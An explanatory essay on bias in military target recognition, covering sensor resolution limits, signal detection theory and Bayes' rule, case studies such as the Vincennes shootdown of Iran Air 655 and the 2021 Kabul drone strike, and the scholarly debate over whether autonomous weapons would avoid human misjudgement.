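# Human and Machine Bias in Military Target Recognition

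## What do target recognition and bias mean?

Target recognition means deciding what a detected object or person is, for example whether a vehicle is a tank or a lorry. Armed forces have to do this before they use a weapon, and today both people and software take part. Both make random mistakes as well as mistakes that lean in one direction. In 1988, for instance, the crew of the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner that they had mistaken for an attacking fighter.

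Engineers call the software side automatic target recognition. The textbook chapter *Definitions and Performance Measures* defines the term narrowly as processing sensor data without human help to locate and classify targets. In aided target recognition, a person still takes part in the decision and the machine reduces their workload. Most real systems also fit this description. A recogniser is the whole chain of software that turns sensor data into a target label, including tracking and reference data. The classifier is its trained component, which assigns a class and a score.

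### From detection to identification

*Target Acquisition Performance Modeling of Infrared Imaging Systems* (Ratches, Vollmerhausen and Driggers, 2001) defines the steps into which the US Army divides target acquisition. Detection means distinguishing an object of possible military interest from the background. Recognition means determining the object's class, such as truck, personnel carrier or tank. Identification means determining which member of the class it is, such as an M60 or an M48 tank.

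Each step needs more detail than the one before. John Johnson, of the Army's night-vision laboratory, measured how much more in experiments he reported in 1958. He found the finest pattern of bars that observers could make out through a viewing device, then counted how many pairs of these bars, or cycles, would fit across the target. He usually counted across a vehicle's height and a person's width. According to *History and Evolution of the Johnson Criteria* (Sjaardema, Smith and Birch, 2015), his observers needed about 1 cycle for detection, 4 for recognition and 6.4 for identification to have an even chance of success.

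The number of cycles resolved across a target is inversely proportional to its distance. With a device that resolves 2 cycles per milliradian, and at constant contrast, observers have an even chance of detecting a vehicle 2.3 metres high at 4.6 kilometres, of recognising it at 1.15 kilometres and of identifying it at about 700 metres. Between 1.15 and 4.6 kilometres, a crew may well know that something is there without being able to see what it is. Expectation can most affect their judgement at these distances.

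Johnson's figures are averages over a group of observers under good contrast, and individuals differ a great deal. Sjaardema and colleagues describe a 1969 experiment with letters and numbers in which individual scores ranged from 50% to 97%. The models that grew out of Johnson's work mostly omit such differences. Ratches and colleagues acknowledge that theirs never included training, motivation or reward.

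The names of the steps also vary between programmes. In one American programme that dealt with people on foot, "identified" meant only that the person was carrying a large weapon rather than timber or a farm tool. Even correctly naming a tank's type may not answer the main question of whether it is friendly or hostile, since both NATO members and their adversaries have owned T-72s.

### What the sensors record

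An optical camera records the light that objects reflect. Its images show shape and colour and are easy for people to interpret, but the camera needs light and reasonably clear air. Camouflage paint or deep shadow can also break up a vehicle's outline.

An infrared camera records heat radiation, so it works at night. It distinguishes a target from the surrounding ground by their difference in temperature. Parts of a vehicle at the same temperature as the background blend into it, and exhaust can warm the ground and add a shape that is not part of the vehicle.

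Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) sends out microwaves from a moving platform and builds an image of the ground from the echoes, by day or night and through cloud. The image looks little like a photograph. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) explains that it contains a grainy pattern called speckle, geometric distortions and radar shadows. Small changes in viewing angle can alter which parts of a vehicle return the strongest echoes, so the same tank may produce quite different images from two directions.

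A person and a recogniser on the same aircraft may not receive the same data. *Definitions and Performance Measures* gives the example of software that takes in 120 finely graded frames a second while the operator watches 30 coarser ones with markings drawn over them. An operator checking a label on the screen therefore sometimes has less data than the software had.

### How a classifier turns an image into a decision

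In the basic design, a first stage scans the image for spots that stand out. The classifier then rejects those that are clutter (anything that is not a target, such as ground, trees or buildings) and assigns a class to each remaining object.

Developers train the classifier on labeled images. For each one, the program computes a score for every class, compares the scores with the label, and adjusts its internal numbers to reduce the error. Over many rounds it learns features that separate the classes in those images, but the developers don't specify which features it uses. The labels can also be wrong, because in images from field trials they are often an analyst's opinion of what an object was.

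A classifier's score of 0.8 for "tank" can be read as an 80% probability only under certain conditions, chiefly that the training images and the images in use are random samples from the same population. Many classifiers are also built on the assumption that all classes are equally common. The list of classes is never complete, so the classifier has to put an unfamiliar vehicle into one of its known classes unless the designers have provided an answer such as "other".

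A recogniser with a threshold of 0.7 reports every object that scores above 0.7 as a target. A lower threshold misses fewer targets but produces more false alarms, which are non-targets reported as targets. A buyer can learn almost nothing from the detection rate alone, because a recogniser that reported a target at every point of the image would detect every target. Engineers therefore plot the detection rate against the false-alarm rate for every possible threshold, as a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The curve is measured on the test images, so a threshold that gave 5% false alarms on them may give a different rate on others.

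### Sensitivity and criterion

Signal detection theory describes people and machines in the same terms. It assumes that each decision is based on a reading on a scale of evidence. Targets tend to produce higher readings than non-targets, but the two ranges overlap. Sensitivity is how well the observer can tell the two classes apart, measured by the distance between the ranges. The criterion is the reading above which the observer answers "target". It can change while sensitivity stays the same. *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* notes that this can happen when the rewards for hits or the penalties for false alarms change.

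Both quantities follow from two observed rates, the share of targets called targets (H) and the share of non-targets called targets (F):

sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F)

criterion: c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

Here z converts a percentage into standard deviations on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A positive c means reluctance to say "target", and a negative c means readiness to say it. The formulas assume that both ranges are bell curves of equal width.

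*Acute threat enhances perceptual sensitivity without affecting the decision criterion* reports an experiment in which threat slightly raised sensitivity but had no detectable effect on the criterion. Under threat of a shock, volunteers detected 68% of targets, compared with 65% when they were safe, and d′ rose from 1.55 to 1.66. The criterion varied much more with how often targets appeared. In the safe trials, c was 0.57 when targets were rare and 0.21 when they were frequent. The result is evidence against the assumption that fear simply makes people more willing to shoot, but the effect of threat was small, and a laboratory experiment provides little evidence about a crew under missile attack.

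Bias can affect either the criterion or sensitivity. Researchers who use shooting tasks, in which participants decide whether to "shoot" armed and unarmed figures, usually locate it in the criterion. *Psychological impact of mass violence depends on affective tone of media content*, for example, treats bias as the tendency to choose "shoot" whatever the picture shows. A recogniser with too low a threshold has the same fault, which its operators can correct by raising the threshold. The fault would lie in sensitivity if the training images showed lorries only from the side and the classifier could not tell a lorry from a launcher when it saw either from behind. These errors would be just as systematic, but moving the threshold would only reduce false alarms at the expense of more misses, or the reverse.

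### Bayes' rule and rare targets

How far an alarm deserves belief depends on something outside the sensor: how common targets are. Bayes' rule states the connection, most simply in odds:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The odds before the evidence express the prior, which is the probability of a class before taking the current sensor reading into account. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the reading if the object is a target, divided by its probability if the object is not.

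Suppose 1,000 vehicles are on the roads of a region and 10 of them are missile launchers. A recogniser finds 90% of launchers and raises a false alarm on 5% of other vehicles. It flags about 9 launchers and about 50 other vehicles, so only about 15% of its alarms are right. The same result can be calculated with odds. The prior odds that a vehicle is a launcher are 10 to 990, or 1 to 99. The likelihood ratio of an alarm is 90% divided by 5%, or 18. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives odds of 18 to 99, which is again a probability of about 15%.

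Cazares (2017), in *The Threat Detection System That Cried Wolf*, uses nearly the same figures for an imaginary air-cargo scanner. Developers are satisfied with the 90% detection rate and 5% false-alarm rate, but operators find that only 15% of alarms are real and may stop listening to them. She cites the 1987 attack on an American warship off Bahrain, in which an Iraqi jet killed 37 sailors. According to press reports, somebody on the ship had switched off an audible radar alarm because its beeping bothered him.

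A different threshold does not abolish the problem. The recogniser in the example has a d′ of about 2.9. If that stays fixed and only the criterion moves, the formulas above give these averages:

| Criterion | Launchers flagged, of 10 | Other vehicles flagged, of 990 | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loose (c = −0.5) | 9.8 | 166 | 6% |
| As in the example (c = 0.18) | 9 | 50 | 15% |
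| Strict (c = 1) | 6.8 | 7 | 50% |

At the strict setting half of the alarms are still wrong, and three launchers in ten go undetected.

The same arithmetic applies to a classifier's score. If developers trained the classifier on equal numbers of launchers and other vehicles, a well-founded score of 0.8 means the odds are 4 to 1 that a vehicle is a launcher when the two are equally common. On these roads, the same score means odds of 4 to 99, or a probability of about 4%.

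A second sensor with the same error rates would multiply the odds by 18 again and bring the probability to about 77%, but only if its errors are independent of the first sensor's. The second factor of 18 does not apply if the same decoy fools both sensors, or if the person who reads the second image has already made up his mind because of the first.

### What "bias" means

In everyday speech, a biased person is partial or prejudiced. In statistics, a bias is a systematic deviation, as opposed to random scatter, and the term carries no blame. The social sense concerns unfairness to groups of people. Blanchard and Bruun (2024), in *Bias in Military Artificial Intelligence*, found no agreed definition among experts or governments. They observe that writers who want reliable systems tend to use the word neutrally, while those who worry about discrimination use it for harm. They propose that policymakers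 define bias in the social sense, as skewed performance that leads to unjustifiably different behaviour depending on characteristics such as race, gender or class.

A recogniser that confuses two types of tank in snow is statistically biased but not unfair to anyone. Blanchard and Bruun give an example of bias that is both statistical and unfair. Software meant to identify protected civilian buildings may have learned to recognise places of worship from examples of Western churches, and would then protect some communities better than others.

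A prior can make an analyst's judgements more accurate. If sound intelligence puts 100 launchers among the 1,000 vehicles, an alarm from the same recogniser is correct about two times in three, and an analyst who ignored the intelligence would make worse judgements. A prior does harm when it is wrong, out of date, or counted twice, first as the starting odds and again by changing how someone reads the image.

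This double counting is a form of cognitive bias, a systematic error in human judgement. Confirmation bias is seeking or weighting evidence so that it supports an existing belief. For example, an analyst who suspects a launcher looks for the tube and ignores the cargo. Scenario fulfilment is fitting new information to a whole situation that people believe they are in. People who believe they are under attack, for instance, fit each new report to the attack and neglect what contradicts it. Automation bias is accepting a machine's output when other available evidence should have led the person to reject it.

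Software has its own faults. In shortcut learning, a classifier relies on a cue that separates the classes in its data but is not the object itself. For example, if every launcher in the training images stands on concrete, the classifier may rely on the concrete to identify launchers. Distribution shift is a difference between the data a classifier was trained on and the data it processes in use, caused, for example, by a new season, another radar or a steeper viewing angle. Brittleness is a sharp loss of accuracy after a small or ordinary change in conditions.

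The three often occur together. Much of the research on radar recognition has used an American set of vehicle images called MSTAR. Zhou and colleagues report that radar recognition models often lose accuracy when the viewing angle, the target's configuration or the sensor setting changes. One reason they give is that the models may have relied on correlations that hold only within one data set. For example, a classifier that had learned to associate launchers with concrete could pass every test on images from the same site but miss a launcher on grass.

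## How have expectations misled trained crews?

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the inquiry. His report appears in the Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), with comments by the two officers who reviewed it, General George Crist and Admiral William Crowe. The ship's computer tapes gave Fogarty's team a detailed record of what the radar had measured. But Roberts (1992) points out in *Reconstructing Combat Decisions* that the ship did not record the crew's internal voice circuits, so what crew members told one another is known only from their memories.

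### The last seven minutes of Flight 655

The crew had reasons to expect an attack. In late June Iran had moved at least one F-14 fighter to Bandar Abbas, a joint military and civilian airfield. Intelligence reports had warned of trouble over the 4 July weekend, and Iranian fighters had flown during a sea battle in the same area in April. The year before, an Iraqi jet had hit USS Stark, the warship off Bahrain whose crew had switched off an alarm.

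That morning Iranian gunboats fired at or near the cruiser's helicopter. Vincennes and a frigate, USS Elmer Montgomery, went after them and opened fire at 06:43 Greenwich time. Cox (2018), in *The Fog of War*, an account by the director of the Navy's history office, adds that both ships had crossed into Iranian waters and that Vincennes had a reputation for aggressive handling. The Airbus took off four minutes after the shooting began, on a scheduled flight to Dubai, and headed towards the ships. The tapes and the testimony give this sequence:

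| Time | Distance from the ship (nautical miles) | Altitude on the ship's radar (feet) | Events on board |
|---|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | 47 | 900 | The radar detects an aircraft leaving Bandar Abbas |
| 06:50 | 34 | 6,160 | An operator reports a military code and a possible F-14 |
| 06:51 | 29 | 7,000 | The ship reports an F-14 and obtains permission to fire at 20 miles, after a warning |
| 06:52 | 20 | 10,000 | The captain holds his fire |
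| 06:53 | 16 | 11,230 | Calls of falling altitude follow later in this minute |
| 06:54:05 | about 12 | about 12,400 | The captain turns the firing key |
| 06:54:43 | 8 | 13,500 | The missiles hit |

The "F-14" label came from a transponder, a device on an aircraft that answers a radar query with a code. Flight 655 answered only in Mode III, which both civilian and military aircraft use. But the identification supervisor on Vincennes also saw a code in Mode II, a military mode, and the crew associated that code with Iranian F-14s.

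Fogarty's explanation lies in how the equipment worked. To query an aircraft, the operator selected it on his screen, and the equipment then checked for replies from the aircraft's distance. The selection symbol followed the aircraft, but the distance being checked did not change until someone reset it by hand. The supervisor had selected the Airbus as it left the runway and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds. His equipment was therefore still checking for replies from the airfield, and unusual atmospheric conditions that day could have carried the reply of a military aircraft parked there to the ship.

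The supervisor had also looked through the list of commercial flights, which included Flight 655, but the aircraft was taking off 27 minutes late. Dotterway (1992), in *Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems*, concludes that the supervisor ruled the flight out because of the delay. Cox also blames the darkness in the control room and the time zone change between Bandar Abbas and Dubai.

The crew had a chance to correct the error. After the report of the military code, another sailor, the tactical information coordinator, queried the aircraft again and received only Mode III, and the military code never reappeared. One officer told the captain that the aircraft might be commercial. The captain acknowledged the remark, but the crew did not change the label. Crist says that the officer who advised the captain on air defence accepted the reports without checking the altitude on his own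 console.

The captain, Will Rogers, had about 3 minutes 40 seconds between learning of a possible threat and deciding to fire. One of his guns had jammed, and a hard turn at 30 knots to aim the other had thrown books and equipment across the control room. He was paying most of his attention to the gunboats, which he thought were the more immediate danger.

Rogers later listed sixteen indications that had led him to fire. Several of them have likelihood ratios close to 1, because an airliner could easily have produced them. The aircraft did not answer the warnings, but its pilot was busy with the climb and air traffic control, and Fogarty thought he was probably not listening to the civilian distress frequency. The ship detected no radar on the aircraft, which Rogers considered compatible with a fighter that had switched its radar off, but the ship was also unlikely to pick up an Airbus's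 weather radar at that angle. The aircraft was 3 to 4 miles from the centre of its airway, but still inside it, since the airway was 20 miles wide.

Standing orders reinforced the expectation. The regional command had told its ships to label every aircraft from Iran "unknown assumed enemy", guidance that Crist later had corrected. Under this rule, a crew could misidentify an aircraft even if they perceived everything correctly. Crowe believed that the crew would have acted the same way without the F-14 report, since they would still have presumed that an aircraft nobody had cleared was an enemy.

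### The view from USS Sides

The frigate USS Sides, about 18 nautical miles away, tracked the same aircraft and received the same F-14 label. Her captain, David Carlson, had the ship's missile radar lock on to the aircraft because a fighter would probably have reacted, but it did not. According to Cox, Carlson concluded from this, the steady climb and the lack of military emissions that it was an airliner. He assumed that the cruiser's more advanced radar gave its crew a better picture than he had, and did not pass on his judgement.

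Testimony in the Department of Defense report complicates the contrast. Carlson remembered judging the aircraft harmless partly because it would not pass close to his ship and partly because he doubted that an F-14 could do much against ships. He then turned to an Iranian patrol plane in the west. His reasons explain why he did not feel threatened, but they do not show that he recognised an Airbus. Two of his operators recalled identifying it as an Iranian flight carrying pilgrims, and one said he had told the officer in charge of the ship's weapons, who could not remember hearing it. Unlike the cruiser, Sides was not in a gunfight. The comparison shows that a crew could resist the label with the evidence available that morning, but not that Carlson's crew would have done so in the cruiser's position.

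### Scenario fulfilment or a reused number?

The aircraft climbed until the missiles hit it. Yet in about the last half-minute before the decision to fire, the tactical information coordinator was calling out that it was descending, and several others later remembered a descent. Fogarty could not explain this, and after his hearings closed on 19 July he asked a Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist for help.

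Fogarty's report of 28 July draws on their analysis. He wrote that "stress, task fixation, and unconscious distortion of data may have played a major role", and that the coordinator, once he had heard of the military code, appeared to have unconsciously distorted the data to fit a preconceived scenario. Fogarty followed this with the words "scenario fulfillment" in brackets, the earliest dated use of the phrase in the inquiry's papers. Crist's comments of 5 August quote a longer explanation of the idea, in which the mind rejects data that do not fit, so the phrase probably came from the medical team.

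Fogarty also suggested, more simply, that the coordinator may have read out distances that others took for altitudes, or confused the two on his own screen. An approaching aircraft's distance falls, so a listener could hear "fourteen, twelve, eleven" as a descent in thousands of feet. At least one crew member seems to have remembered an altitude from after the missiles struck. The air control supervisor recalled 7,800 feet at 6 miles, which was the height of the falling wreckage about half a minute after impact.

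Rogers rejected the psychological account. His book quotes the medical team as finding it "highly implausible" that five or more experienced people at separate consoles would all make the same misreading. Roberts identifies this team as the one Fogarty had consulted, but Fogarty cited his team's conclusions on 28 July, and the three-day visit that Roberts describes ended on 7 August. There may have been two visits or two teams. The argument also depends on the witnesses having reached their view independently, which Crowe doubted. They shared a voice circuit on which the coordinator was repeating his reports and, by one account, shouting.

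Rogers prefers an explanation based on track numbers, the four-digit labels that ships on a data network use for aircraft. Dotterway, an Air Force officer who interviewed him for her thesis, describes the steps. Vincennes first gave the airliner the number 4474, and Sides reported the same aircraft as 4131. Software on Vincennes identified the two tracks as the same aircraft, adopted 4131 and released 4474 without alerting anybody. Another American ship then happened to give 4474 to a Navy A-6 attack aircraft over the Gulf of Oman, and a British ship brought that track into the cruiser's network.

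When the airliner was about 20 miles away, Rogers asked, "What is 4474 doing?" Somebody typed in the number and answered that the aircraft was descending at more than 450 knots. On this account, that was true of the A-6, not the airliner.

The tapes support part of this. At 06:52, a fire-control console displayed track 4474 for five seconds, showing an aircraft 110 miles away at 11,900 feet and 448 knots. The airliner never exceeded about 385 knots, yet two of the crew remembered speeds of 445 and 450 knots, and the ship's later report gave 445. These speeds fit the A-6 better than the airliner. One operator also recalled announcing a descent when the aircraft was between 25 and 20 miles away, about when the old number, 4474, was back in use.

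A reused track number could explain one wrong answer at 20 miles, but it does not easily explain the series of wrong calls that followed. A console that displayed the A-6's altitude would also have displayed its distance, but the witnesses remembered low altitudes at 6 to 15 miles. The system dropped track 4474 forty seconds after the five-second reading, at about 06:53:45 at the latest. The coordinator began calling out falling altitudes at about that time and continued until the missiles were launched. Fogarty concluded that the altitudes reaching the captain had been correct until those calls began, although he had to rely on testimony because there was no voice recording.

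Dotterway's statistics add little to this. She selected the memories that differed most from the airliner's recorded path and found that they formed a descending line, consistent with the five-second reading. Memories chosen because they were too low late in the flight will tend to form a descending line whatever caused the errors.

Fogarty ruled out a "track crossover", meaning that two aircraft had shared the number 4131. That finding does not address Rogers's account, which requires only that somebody asked about an aircraft by its old number. According to Roberts, Rogers said that Fogarty's team had been briefed on the matter, but she found no sign of it in the final report. Cox presents the reused number as fact, but *The Vicennes incident*, a paper written more than five years after the shooting, still treats it as only one possible explanation.

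The sources agree that the airliner was climbing inside its airway and sending only a Mode III code, and that the crew attached a military code to it by mistake. They disagree about where the reports of a descent came from and how much they mattered. Crist thought the last report might have been pivotal, while Crowe doubted it was decisive.

Data association means assigning each measurement to the right object. The military code was very probably a data-association error, in which a real signal from one aircraft was assigned to another, and the reports of a descent may have begun with the same kind of error. Even a calm crew could have started with this false information. Expectation does more to explain why the crew still believed it after a second query failed to confirm it. Software that receives a code from the wrong aircraft also starts with false information, although the roboticist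 Ronald Arkin has since cited the case in favour of autonomous weapons.

Roberts also traces how a conjecture came to be treated as a finding. Fogarty had written that stress "may" have played a major role. In October 1988, five psychologists who had read his report but had not examined the crew told Congress that failures of judgement under stress had clearly contributed. Congress then funded the Navy's research on decisions under stress, and the researchers used Vincennes as an example.

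Accident investigators know the outcome and look for the errors that led to it. They do not count the times the same expectation led a crew to the right decision. On 2 July, for example, the cruiser USS Halsey had warned away two Iranian aircraft near the strait, and nobody investigated whether her crew had reasoned well.

### Kabul and USS Gettysburg

The American drone strike in Kabul on 29 August 2021 followed about eight hours of surveillance, so lack of time cannot explain the mistake. Three days earlier, a suicide bomber had killed 13 American service members and about 170 Afghans at the airport, and intelligence reports warned of another attack involving a white Toyota Corolla. Analysts followed a white Corolla driven by Zemari Ahmadi, who worked for an American aid organisation. They interpreted his stops as preparations for a bombing and the containers he loaded as explosives; his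 colleagues said the containers held water. The missile killed him and nine other civilians, seven of them children.

Lieutenant General Sami Said, the inspector general of the Air Force, reviewed the strike and in November 2021 attributed it to execution errors combined with confirmation bias and poor communication. He found no violation of the law. The video showed a child at the scene about two minutes before the launch, but he said a viewer would have had to be looking for a child to see one. He recommended that strike teams include people assigned to challenge the prevailing interpretation.

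More observation had not helped, because each new stop was ambiguous and the analysts interpreted it based on what they already believed. Eight hours of such video therefore provided few independent pieces of evidence. Said also had the benefit of hindsight, but his hypothesis is more specific than "stress" and fits a long surveillance better than a short emergency.

On 22 December 2024, after a night of attacks by Yemen's Houthi forces, the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18 fighter over the Red Sea. The cruiser's crew had mistaken returning American jets for incoming anti-ship missiles. Both of the fighter's crew members ejected and survived. The Navy's investigation, published in December 2025, found that the carrier group had poor cohesion, that the cruiser had trained too little with it, and that the cruiser's crew did not challenge one another forcefully enough. As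 in the Vincennes case, an attack was under way and a wrong label went unchallenged. The case adds little on the psychology of expectation, since the findings mainly concern training and teamwork. Patriot missile crews also shot down allied aircraft in 2003, but in those cases the software had supplied the wrong label.

### Experiments that change only the expectation

In a study published in 2020, the criminologist Paul Taylor put 306 serving American police officers through the same video simulation and varied only what they were led to expect. A dispatcher sent each officer to a possible trespasser, who quickly pulled a mobile phone from his pocket. Of the officers told nothing more, 28% shot him. The share was 6% among those also told that the man was holding a phone, and 62% among those told that he appeared to be holding a gun.

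The officers were trained and the decision was close to their daily work, so the result is more relevant to military crews than most laboratory findings. It does not show that the officers reasoned badly, because a report of a gun is evidence, and an officer who trusts it should expect a gun. Their expectation was wrong, as the crew's was on Vincennes once the F-14 label had spread. The experiment cannot distinguish officers who reasonably relied on a false report from officers who misperceived the phone.

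Weapon-identification studies use much simpler pictures. In a study published in 2001, the psychologist Keith Payne showed volunteers a Black or a white face for a fifth of a second, followed by a handgun or a tool. When they had to answer within half a second, they mistook tools for guns more often after a Black face than after a white one. Without the deadline they made few errors, but they still recognised guns faster after a Black face.

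Joshua Correll and colleagues built a video game based on the same idea in 2002. Players saw Black and white men holding either a gun or a harmless object such as a phone, and had to press "shoot" or "don't shoot". They lost 40 points for missing an armed man and 20 for shooting an unarmed one, so the rules favoured shooting. With a deadline of 630 milliseconds, players shot unarmed Black men more often than unarmed white men. They could tell armed from unarmed men about equally well for both groups, but needed less evidence to shoot a Black man. In 2007 the same team reported that police officers' response speeds also differed by the target's race but, unlike civilians, officers needed nearly the same evidence to shoot Black and white men.

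Applying results from students to soldiers is risky because, as the comparison with police officers suggests, training seems to change which errors people make. The task also differs from the one on Vincennes, because players judge a picture of a person in under a second, while a ship's crew spends minutes on codes, numbers and spoken reports about an aircraft that nobody can see. These studies show that expectation can shift a decision when the picture stays the same, but they do not measure how large the shift would be in a control room or how it spreads from one person to another.

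### Rare targets

Expectation can also make people miss a target. In a 2005 experiment, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to look for a tool in cluttered images resembling X-rays of luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. The same group later attributed most of the increase to a shift in the criterion, and found the effect in newly trained airport screeners as well. Volunteers in the threat experiment described earlier were also more reluctant to report a target when targets were rare.

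Almost everything a sentry or image analyst sees on a quiet watch is harmless, as it was for the luggage searchers. Stark's crew did not expect the aircraft that attacked them to fire. Fourteen months later, the crew of Vincennes had that attack in mind when they mistook an airliner for an attacking aircraft and shot it down.

Bayes' rule partly justifies a stricter criterion for rare targets. Whether the criterion is too strict depends on how harmful a miss would be. A commander who tells a crew to expect an attack can make them less likely to miss one, but unless the warning also improves their ability to tell hostile aircraft from harmless ones, they will fire on more of the harmless ones.

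## Would an autonomous system escape fixed beliefs?

Roboticists call a weapon autonomous if, once given a task, it can select and attack a target without further human intervention. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, believes that such weapons could eventually obey the laws of war better than soldiers do. One of his reasons is that a machine could avoid scenario fulfilment, which he considers a partial cause of the attack on Flight 655. A machine doesn't feel fear or fatigue as a crew does, but every recogniser starts from assumptions that people gave it, and in some designs these are as hard to correct as a frightened crew's beliefs.

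### Arkin's claim

In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010), Arkin gives six reasons for optimism. A robot need not protect itself, so it can hold its fire when unsure what a target is. It can carry sensors that people lack, such as radar that penetrates walls. Its designers can leave out fear and anger. It can combine information from many sources faster than a person can, and monitor the soldiers it works with and report misconduct. He writes that avoiding scenario fulfilment "is possible" and that robots "need not be vulnerable to such patterns of behavior".

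Both phrases describe what designers might achieve. Arkin does not explain in the article how a robot would avoid the error, and he cites no test in which one did. He also lists "daunting problems" that remain, including developing software that can discriminate between targets well enough, especially between combatants and non-combatants. In a later essay, *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, he says better-than-human performance is attainable in narrowly defined situations, "but not soon and not easily". He supports a moratorium until the technology meets international standards.

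Most of his evidence about people concerns misconduct. He cites a 2006 survey by the US Army Surgeon General's office in which about 10% of soldiers and marines in Iraq reported mistreating non-combatants, and 17% agreed that all non-combatants should be treated as insurgents. A robot without anger might behave better than these soldiers even if it recognised targets no better than they did. For honest misidentification he relies on Vincennes. In 2010 he wrote that scenario fulfilment was believed to have partly contributed to the shooting, but in the later essay he wrote that such failings "are believed to have led to" it. Fogarty had offered the idea only as a possibility.

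Arkin's point about self-preservation is easier to test, because it concerns the threshold for firing. Let F be the harm of shooting at a harmless aircraft and M the harm of letting an attacker through. Firing does less expected harm than waiting if the probability p that the aircraft is an attacker satisfies

p > F / (F + M)

If the two harms are equal, as they roughly are for an airliner and a crewed warship, the threshold for firing is 50%. For an unmanned boat whose loss would be a hundredth as bad, it rises to 99%. This stricter threshold makes sense only when the robot alone is at risk. An autonomous air-defence system on a crewed ship protects the same sailors as a human-operated one, so its owners have the same reason to set it to fire early.

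Extra sensors would have helped less on Vincennes, because its radar measured the airliner's climb correctly. A network that combines information faster can also spread a wrong label quickly, which is how USS Sides received the F-14 label.

### Heller's case and his critics

Kevin Jon Heller, an international lawyer at the University of Copenhagen, makes a fuller argument from human weakness in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023). He contends that critics compare autonomous weapons with an imaginary soldier who sees accurately, reasons well and stays calm. Human Rights Watch, for instance, expects a soldier to understand that children with toy guns are playing, partly because he can recognise their mother's fear. In Heller's more realistic version, the soldier has not slept for 36 hours and recently saw a friend die, and the children are fifteen-year-old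 boys. The soldier may also misread the mother's face, since people in experiments often mistake fear for sadness and sadness for anger.

Heller then describes seven kinds of cognitive bias. The evidence closest to target recognition comes from experiments in which trained operators of the Patriot air-defence system judged aircraft that behaved partly like friends and partly like enemies. According to Heller, misleading information harmed their judgement more when it came early. This is anchoring, in which a first impression governs how people interpret what follows. The experiments are more relevant here than most laboratory work because the operators were doing something close to their own job.

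He also cites the 2015 American attack on a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Afghanistan, which killed dozens of civilians. In his account, the attackers already believed that the building was a Taliban base, and treated its arches as confirmation because a nearby base had similar ones. Arches are common in the region, so their likelihood ratio was close to 1. Heller borrows a similar hypothetical case from the RAND Corporation, a research institute. A commander looking for three officials in a white Jeep with a black roof destroys a matching car full of civilians, having ignored that most cars in the area match. If 60% of other cars fit the description and the officials' car certainly does, a match multiplies the odds that a car is theirs by only about 1.7.

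In other studies Heller cites, American military cadets mistook tools for guns more often after seeing the face of a Middle Eastern man in traditional clothing, and students who held a gun were more likely than students who held a ball to classify objects in other people's hands as guns. But Heller wrongly describes the players in the 2002 video-game study by Correll and colleagues as police officers. They were students and other civilians. The team's 2007 results for actual officers, described earlier, weaken his case about trained shooters.

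Heller concludes from these weaknesses and the rapid progress of sensors and AI that autonomous weapons will eventually comply with the law better than soldiers. Schwarz and Renic (2025), in *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason*, object that he compares real people with an ideal machine. They examine two figures he used for machine performance. One, 94.78% accuracy in object recognition, came from a company's own material. The other, "nearly 95%" certainty in detecting weapons, came from a promotional video for a product that looks for concealed weapons in places such as shopping malls and hotels. Neither figure measures how often a recogniser would correctly identify a half-hidden vehicle in a war. Schwarz and Renic add that developers often build and test autonomous systems on small, synthetic or unsuitable data, and that slight differences between those data and the battlefield can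 change a system's behaviour.

In *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, legal scholar Marta Bo (2025) argues that machines don't escape human bias, because people's assumptions enter when they label training data, choose features and decide what the system should look for. She also doubts that anyone can show machines to be more accurate than people, because there are no statistics on how often people make targeting errors.

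Heller (2025), in *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, concedes that the problems with training data are serious but argues that soldiers' training has the same limits, since no exercise can reproduce every situation or a realistic fear of death. He asks only that a weapon comply with the law at least as well as soldiers would in the same situation, and he puts the burden of proof on the state that wants to use it. He thinks weapons may meet this standard fairly soon in the air and at sea, but perhaps never in close urban combat.

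This is a reasonable standard, but Heller has not shown that any weapon meets it. He answers Bo with psychological experiments and data on marksmanship. His 2023 article cites an Army simulation in which a quarter of 2,000 soldiers fell below the lowest qualifying score of 23 hits out of 40. Heller counts this figure because those soldiers might well hit bystanders, but it does not measure how often soldiers choose the wrong target. Bo's objection about missing statistics therefore stands for target recognition, though it applies equally to anyone who claims that people are better. *Reliability Standards for Autonomous Weapons* goes further and rejects any direct comparison of human and machine reliability, because reliability depends on who uses a system and where. That is a good reason to distrust a single overall figure, but crews and software could still be tested on the same recorded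 contacts.

Heller also accepts that machines have their own biases, which differ from human ones but can equally lead to unlawful attacks. He and Bo therefore disagree more about how much machine bias matters than about whether it exists.

### Where beliefs enter a recogniser

In *Constant care must be taken to address bias in military AI*, Bruun and Bo (2025) expect such biases to be subtler than policy debates suggest. An imaginary air-defence recogniser shows how some of them arise.

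Its developers train the classifier on 900 recordings of fighters and 100 of airliners, because those are the recordings they have. The classifier learns this ratio along with the differences between the aircraft. When a new recording is equally typical of both classes, it gives "fighter" a score of about 90%. If airliners outnumber fighters nine to one where the system operates, the correct figure is 10%. Engineers can make the correction by dividing the odds by the training ratio and multiplying by the local one:

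9 × (1/9) × (1/9) = 1/9

They have to know the local ratio to make this correction. Without it, the recogniser makes an error much like that of a soldier who survives an ambush and then overestimates the chance of another, because its scores depend on which cases somebody recorded, just as his judgement depends on which cases he remembers.

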